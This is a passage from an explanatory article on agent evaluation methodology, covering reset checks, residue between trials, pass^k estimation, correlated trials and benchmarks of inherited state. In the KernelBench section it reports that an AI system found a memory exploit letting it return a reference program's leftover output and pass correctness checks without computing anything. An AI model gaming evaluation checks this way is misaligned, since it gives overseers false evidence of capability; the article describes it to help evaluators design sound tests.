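The read-back covers the values that the researchers list in a reset profile, which serves as the manifest. The profile has to include the controller's internal memory as well as its visible settings. For example, another process has a safety countdown that holds a tank's drain open for about five seconds. If a reset returned the tank to 50% but left the countdown running, the level could be correct during the check and then fall by about 17 percentage points after the trial began.

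Zhou and colleagues completed 240 valid trials with five models, using 118 hours of controller time. The agents reached and sustained the hazardous condition in 75 trials (31.3%). The researchers reran trials that failed because of the infrastructure, keeping the same configuration, and counted refusals as valid but unsuccessful trials.

Each of the 80 combinations of model, controller and process had three valid trials, for a total of 240. Twelve combinations succeeded every time, 42 never succeeded, and 26 had mixed results. Without evidence that the resets had worked, a mixed result could easily have come from different starting states. The read-back makes that less likely, at least for the values it covers. The total includes only valid trials, so it does not show how often a failed check prevented a trial from starting.

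### Checks in simulated environments

Sometimes the correct starting state contains a mistake. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents could recover from errors that other agents had made in τ²-bench, AppWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In one example, an agent had enabled roaming on the wrong phone line. The researchers saved the conversation and the environment just after each error, then had different models continue from there.

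The researchers checked the saved states at two stages. A state was included in the benchmark only if it restored exactly when they replayed the original run. Then, for each new attempt, their software restored a fresh copy and verified it before the model could act. The benchmark has 129 saved states, and 12 models produced 5,760 continuations. Up to 48 attempts could start from the same state (12 models at four levels of help).

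The manifest for such a state has to include the error. Suppose the error is that roaming is on for the wrong line. If one model turns it off and the next reset fails to restore the error, the following model would find the problem already fixed, and the evaluator could credit it with a correction it had not made. Even a few such cases could matter because corrections were rare. On tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard with a known fix, repair instructions raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70 of 228 runs, so ten faulty resets could have doubled the lower figure.

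*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built simulated phone apps from 1,570 recordings of people using real ones. Its first checks confirm that each app contains the required parts, including a reset. These checks show that the app can run but not that it behaves correctly, so separate probes test the reset and repeated actions. Repeating an action is useful because the second attempt may be affected by something the first left behind.

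Wang and colleagues also let the baseline depend on the task. A food-delivery app may start with Xi'an as the selected city in one task and Beijing in another. A residual check therefore needs the right manifest for each task, because a city left over from the previous trial could look like a normal starting value.

Their results also suggest that the check should not rely on the same assumptions as the software it tests. When the system compared its apps with the original recordings, 91.1% of workflows passed all six accuracy tests, compared with 79.1% when it relied on its own validation. This experiment measured how accurately the apps behaved, not how well they reset. But if an evaluator copied its manifest from the reset script, a check for leftover state could likewise miss whatever the script missed.

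### Residue left by the evaluator

An evaluator can contaminate a trial even if no agent has used the environment before. KernelBench tests whether language models can write fast programs for graphics processors. The evaluator checks each program's correctness by comparing its output with that of a reference program. If the reference program runs first, the processor's memory may still contain the correct answer when the submitted program starts. The submitted program could then request a block of memory of the same size, write nothing to it, and return the old contents.

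Sakana AI, which tested its system *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) on KernelBench tasks, acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. One way to prevent programs from returning an old answer is to fill the memory with a wrong value before each submitted program runs. A program that computes nothing would then return the wrong value and fail.

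τ-bench's reward function left a similar kind of residue when it put the reference solution into the database it was grading. In both cases, the evaluator had left the correct answer where it could produce a false pass. The residual check should therefore come after any reference solution, test script or positive control that the evaluator runs before a trial. If the evaluator checks the shop first and then plants a credit of 40 to test the check, the earlier result no longer describes the state in which the agent will start.

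### Reporting failed resets

A report that gives only the number of completed trials does not show how often resets failed. Liu and colleagues propose "reset sentinels" for experiments on large computer systems, in which the same group of computers would run under different conditions in successive periods and would have to return to a comparable state between periods. They suggest that fast methods for saving and restoring environments could help meet the sentinels, but they have not yet run the experiment and do not claim to have shown that the sentinels can be met.

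Their method for reporting violations could also help evaluators report on resets. Let N be the number of events that should have been checked, X the number of violations found, and U the number of events that nobody checked. In the worst case, every unchecked event was also a violation, so the rate is

(X + U)/N

Suppose an evaluator resets the shop 300 times, checks 290 of the resets and finds residue after three of them. Among the checked resets, the failure rate is 3/290, or 1.0%. In the worst case, where all ten unchecked resets also failed, the rate is 13/300, or 4.3%.

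If the evaluator stopped after each of the three detected failures, no agent worked in those environments. Any trials that followed the ten unchecked resets may have started with residue, so they are the greater threat to the results. A report should give the number of detected failures and the number of unchecked resets, along with what the check inspected and how much of the planted residue it found.

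## What independent trials allow an evaluator to conclude

One pass on the shop task does not show whether the agent would complete it every time or only one time in three. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and count how often the agent passes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses these counts to sort tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. An average does not show these differences. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31.2% in all three.

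Such counts are easy to interpret only if the trials are independent, meaning that, given the task and the agent, one trial's result does not affect another's. Ten trials of a very hard task may all fail and still be independent, provided that no failure affects another trial.

### The chance that every trial passes

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k with τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task. If the agent succeeds with probability p each time, then

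pass^k = p^k

The evaluator doesn't know p, so they run n trials, count c successes and calculate

estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, so the estimate is the share of groups of k trials in which every trial passed. Suppose three of four trials of the shop task pass. The four trials form six pairs, and both trials passed in three of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator averages the estimates for its tasks.

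Squaring the observed success rate of 75% is a simpler way to estimate the chance that two trials both succeed, and it gives 56.25%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this method's estimates are too high on average, because it amounts to drawing trials with replacement and so can count the same success twice.

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and identically distributed. Multiplying p by itself is correct only if the trials are independent, and using a single p assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. The estimator gives every group of k trials equal weight, so it assumes that trial 20 began under the same conditions as trial 1, and its average value is p^k only if the trials are also independent. An evaluator can still calculate both when one run changes the next, but as Casheekar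 and Tangirala point out, the result is no longer the chance that k independent trials all succeed.

### Residue that makes later trials pass

Suppose an agent completes the shop task 70% of the time from a fresh start, and the evaluator runs it five times. If the trials are independent, the chance that all five pass is 0.7^5, or 16.8%.

If the reset fails after a success, order 17 stays returned and Ana's credit stays at 40. The next agent sees that the work is done and changes nothing, and the checker passes it. Every trial after the first success therefore passes, so all five pass whenever the first one does, which is 70% of the time.

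| | Independent trials | Residue after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five pass | 16.8% | 70.0% |
| Average success rate | 70.0% | 91.4% |

The average rises because trial 5, for example, fails only if all five attempts fail. An evaluator who saw only these scores would conclude that the agent was more capable and far more consistent than it is.

### How much correlated trials are worth

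Trials can also be correlated without such a strict rule. If their results tend to rise and fall together, each new trial partly repeats what the others have already shown. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of an average. For m trials in which every pair has correlation ρ, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from adding up the variances and covariances. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m results has m variance terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the average:

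(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent trials, so the part in brackets is the design effect.

With 20 trials and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the trials carry about as much information as three independent ones. At a success rate of 70%, the standard error would be about 0.10 if the trials were independent. The correlation multiplies it by the square root of 6.7, to about 0.27. An interval of two standard errors either side of 70% then runs from below 20% to the maximum of 100%.

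When trials are correlated, running more of them barely helps, because the effective number of trials approaches 1/ρ as the number of trials m grows. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective number never exceeds about 3.3.

The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and real correlations can be much smaller. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition for a link between each result and the ones shortly before it. The largest design effect was 1.15, which widens a confidence interval by about 7%, and some were below 1. (These design effects come from a related formula, which lets the correlation between two results vary with how far apart they are in the sequence.) These results come from one set of experiments, but they show that an evaluator can measure the dependence instead of assuming it.

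The design effect corrects only the uncertainty. In the five-trial example, the average is also wrong, at 91.4% instead of 70%, and widening the interval around it does not correct that error.

### Lower scores and the advantage of running second

State left over from an earlier trial can also make a later one fail, for example when leftover credit brings Ana's balance to 80. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay experiment, sharing a service between runs lowered the second run's success rate by 75 percentage points.

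This matters most when an evaluator compares two agents. Suppose agents X and Y both succeed 70% of the time from a fresh start. The evaluator prepares a new shop for each pair of trials, but X always goes first and Y works in whatever X leaves behind:

| What X's success does to the next trial | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the reset works | 70% | 70% |
| Makes it pass | 70% | 91% |
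| Makes it fail | 70% | 21% |

In the second row, Y passes whenever X has succeeded and in 70% of the remaining cases. In the third row, Y can pass only when X has failed. The evaluator would report a large difference between two equally good agents, and repeating the experiment in the same order would reproduce the difference.

### Correlation that no reset removes

Trials can be correlated even when every reset is perfect, usually because they share a task, a model service or a machine.

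#### Shared tasks

Results on the same task tend to agree because some tasks are harder than others. This matters if evaluators use the score to estimate how the agent would perform on similar tasks outside the benchmark, but not if they only want to measure performance on the benchmark's own tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with 20 simulated tasks and 20 trials of each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for a wider population of tasks was 7.3 points. They calculate the variance of the average as

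(τ² + w/N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks and N is the number of trials per task. τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single trial within a task. Running more trials per task reduces only w/N, so the evaluator eventually needs more tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two trials per task reduce the variance of the average score by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. No number of trials can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

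*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. In Miller's example this share is one third, so a correlation of about 0.3 can arise from differences in task difficulty alone.

#### A changing model service

Evaluators often reach a model through a company's online service, which may be slow on some days or run a different version of the model on others. Suppose this makes an agent's success rate 90% on half of all days and 50% on the other half. Its average is still 70%, but if all five trials run on the same day, the chance that they all pass is 31%, compared with 16.8% if the trials were independent.

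*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that if a group of trials shares any hidden condition that changes the success rate, pass^k is higher than it would be for independent trials with the same average success rate. The paper therefore proposes comparing the two values as a quick test for correlated trials.

In Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests, GPT-5.4 passed an average of 65.36% of trials. If every task had been equally hard and the trials independent, it would have passed all 20 trials on about 0.02% of tasks, but it did so on 25.25%. An evaluator cannot determine the cause from this gap alone, because differences in task difficulty can produce such a gap without any residue from earlier trials.

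To look for residue, the evaluator would have to make the comparison within one task, using several separate groups of trials. Even then, the gap can be small. In the five-trial example, the inflated average of 91.4% raised to the fifth power is 64%, only 6 points below the 70% of groups in which every trial passes.

#### Machine load

An agent's program may run out of memory or time because other programs are using the same machine. A reset restores the agent's files but does not free the memory that those programs occupy.

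Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much computing resources matter. Engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The amount specified for each task, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
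| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the resource limit to three times the specified amount prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Beyond that point, extra resources made the tasks easier because agents could install large software packages or run memory-intensive tests.

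The memory limit can therefore favour one agent over another. On a task about fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science packages and ran out of memory when the limit was tight. Others wrote the mathematical code themselves and needed much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with 10 runs each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model service responded more slowly at busy times, but it did not measure this effect.

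### Designing and analysing repeated trials

Evaluators can deal with some of this correlation by mixing the agents' runs in random order over several days, which gives each agent a similar share of slow periods and busy machines. If they test one agent on Monday and another on Tuesday, they cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the agents or the days.

Random order also removes the advantage of running second, but the first run still leaves residue. If a coin toss decides which agent goes first in the example where X's success makes Y pass, both agents average 80.5%. The comparison is fair, but both scores are too high.

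When the agents differ in ability, the comparison between them is also distorted. If their true success rates are 90% and 50%, running them in random order gives average measured rates of 92.5% and 72.5%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 because the weaker agent often benefits from work the stronger one left behind.

An evaluator can group trials that are not independent. For example, 100 trials in 20 shops, with five consecutive trials in each shop and imperfect resets between them, form 20 independent groups. Only the first trial in each shop measures performance from a fresh start, so an evaluator measuring that has 20 usable observations.

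Clustered standard errors keep all the individual results but allow for correlation within each group. Miller gives the formula

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of results, s_i and s_j are two different results from the same group, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum counts every such pair in both orders. If results in a group tend to be above or below average together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

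The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations for language model tests.

The method needs many separate groups. If all 100 trials ran in the same shop, the deviations from the average would cancel out and the formula would give a value close to zero. The result would falsely suggest great precision, because the evaluator would have no independent groups to compare.

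When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task and analyse the differences. This removes much of the variation due to task difficulty. In an example from Miller, where the two agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance of the comparison by a third.

### When inherited state is the object of study

Evaluators sometimes want to know how an agent handles what an earlier agent left behind. *SWE-Residual* tests this with unfinished programming work. Its 198 starting states come from 111 tasks in two benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

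Agents built on three models first attempted the tasks, with up to eight hours per attempt. The researchers kept attempts that the agents had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. Two people then reviewed each of these to confirm that the work was a serious attempt and that the tests matched the request. Of the 207 states that passed this review, the researchers dropped nine because they could not rebuild them, use them or confirm that they still failed.

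Five other models then continued the work. Each received only the original request and the inherited state, with no indication that the earlier attempt had failed. The researchers compared the results with the same agents' attempts from a clean start. These are the results for DeepSWE:

| Agent | Clean start | Inherited start | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 |
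| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 |

On Terminal-Bench, the drops ranged from 20.6 to 34.9 points. The median inherited state in DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the tests, but the agents tended to accept the inherited work without checking it against the request. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

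In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the earlier changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted the work without editing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, although the same model had passed all of them from a clean start. GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, while three other models did so in at most two of 30.

The ranking also changed, with GLM-5.3-Flash leading Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points from a clean start but trailing it by 15.2 points from inherited work. The score formulas use one run per agent from each starting state, so the results provide little evidence about consistency. With 90 DeepSWE tasks, the standard error of each of these differences is roughly 6 or 7 points. That is small enough to support the reversal, but too large to separate Gemini-3.8-Flash from GLM-5.3-Flash on clean starts.

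Having only one run per task matters more for another of the study's results. When starting from inherited work, three of the agents failed 63.4% to 79.0% of the time on DeepSWE tasks they had completed from a clean start. Some of those clean successes were probably lucky. An agent with a 70% chance of completing a task would fail a second clean attempt 30% of the time, so not all of these failures are due to the inherited work. A second clean run of each task would show how many failures to expect without it.

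*SWE-Residual* still depends on exact resets, so each run starts from its own copy of the inherited state. For DeepSWE, the researchers apply the saved changes to the original code. For Terminal-Bench, they restore a saved copy of the machine, including its running processes. As in *SecondChance*, the mistake must be present at the start of every run, or a later agent could inherit an earlier agent's repairs.

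### Are clean starts realistic?

One objection to resetting everything is that people rarely give an agent an untouched environment. Developers return to half-finished code, and one agent may take over from another. *SWE-Residual* supports this objection, because an evaluator who looked only at results from clean starts would choose the wrong agent to continue someone else's work.

This is a good reason to test other starting states, but not to leave residue in place. Residue depends on which agent ran earlier and what the reset missed, so two agents may face different problems under the same task name, and nobody can recreate the conditions afterwards. An evaluator can make the test realistic and keep its trials independent by choosing an inherited state, saving it and giving every agent an identical copy.

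Deciding which states to include is harder. *SWE-Residual* contains only failed work that an agent had submitted as complete, so the performance drops it reports do not predict how much performance falls in everyday use, where some of the inherited work is correct. It also cites FixedBench, which starts agents in projects where someone has already fixed the reported problem. Agents often make unnecessary changes to these projects. An agent that distrusts everything it inherits might do well on SWE-Residual and badly on FixedBench.

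A clean start is still better for measuring whether an agent can do a task in isolation, because no earlier work can help or mislead it. For an assistant that keeps its memory between sessions, the evaluator can let the state build up within a series and start each new series from the same baseline. Twenty series of ten sessions would then provide only 20 independent observations of how the assistant develops, even though there are 200 sessions.
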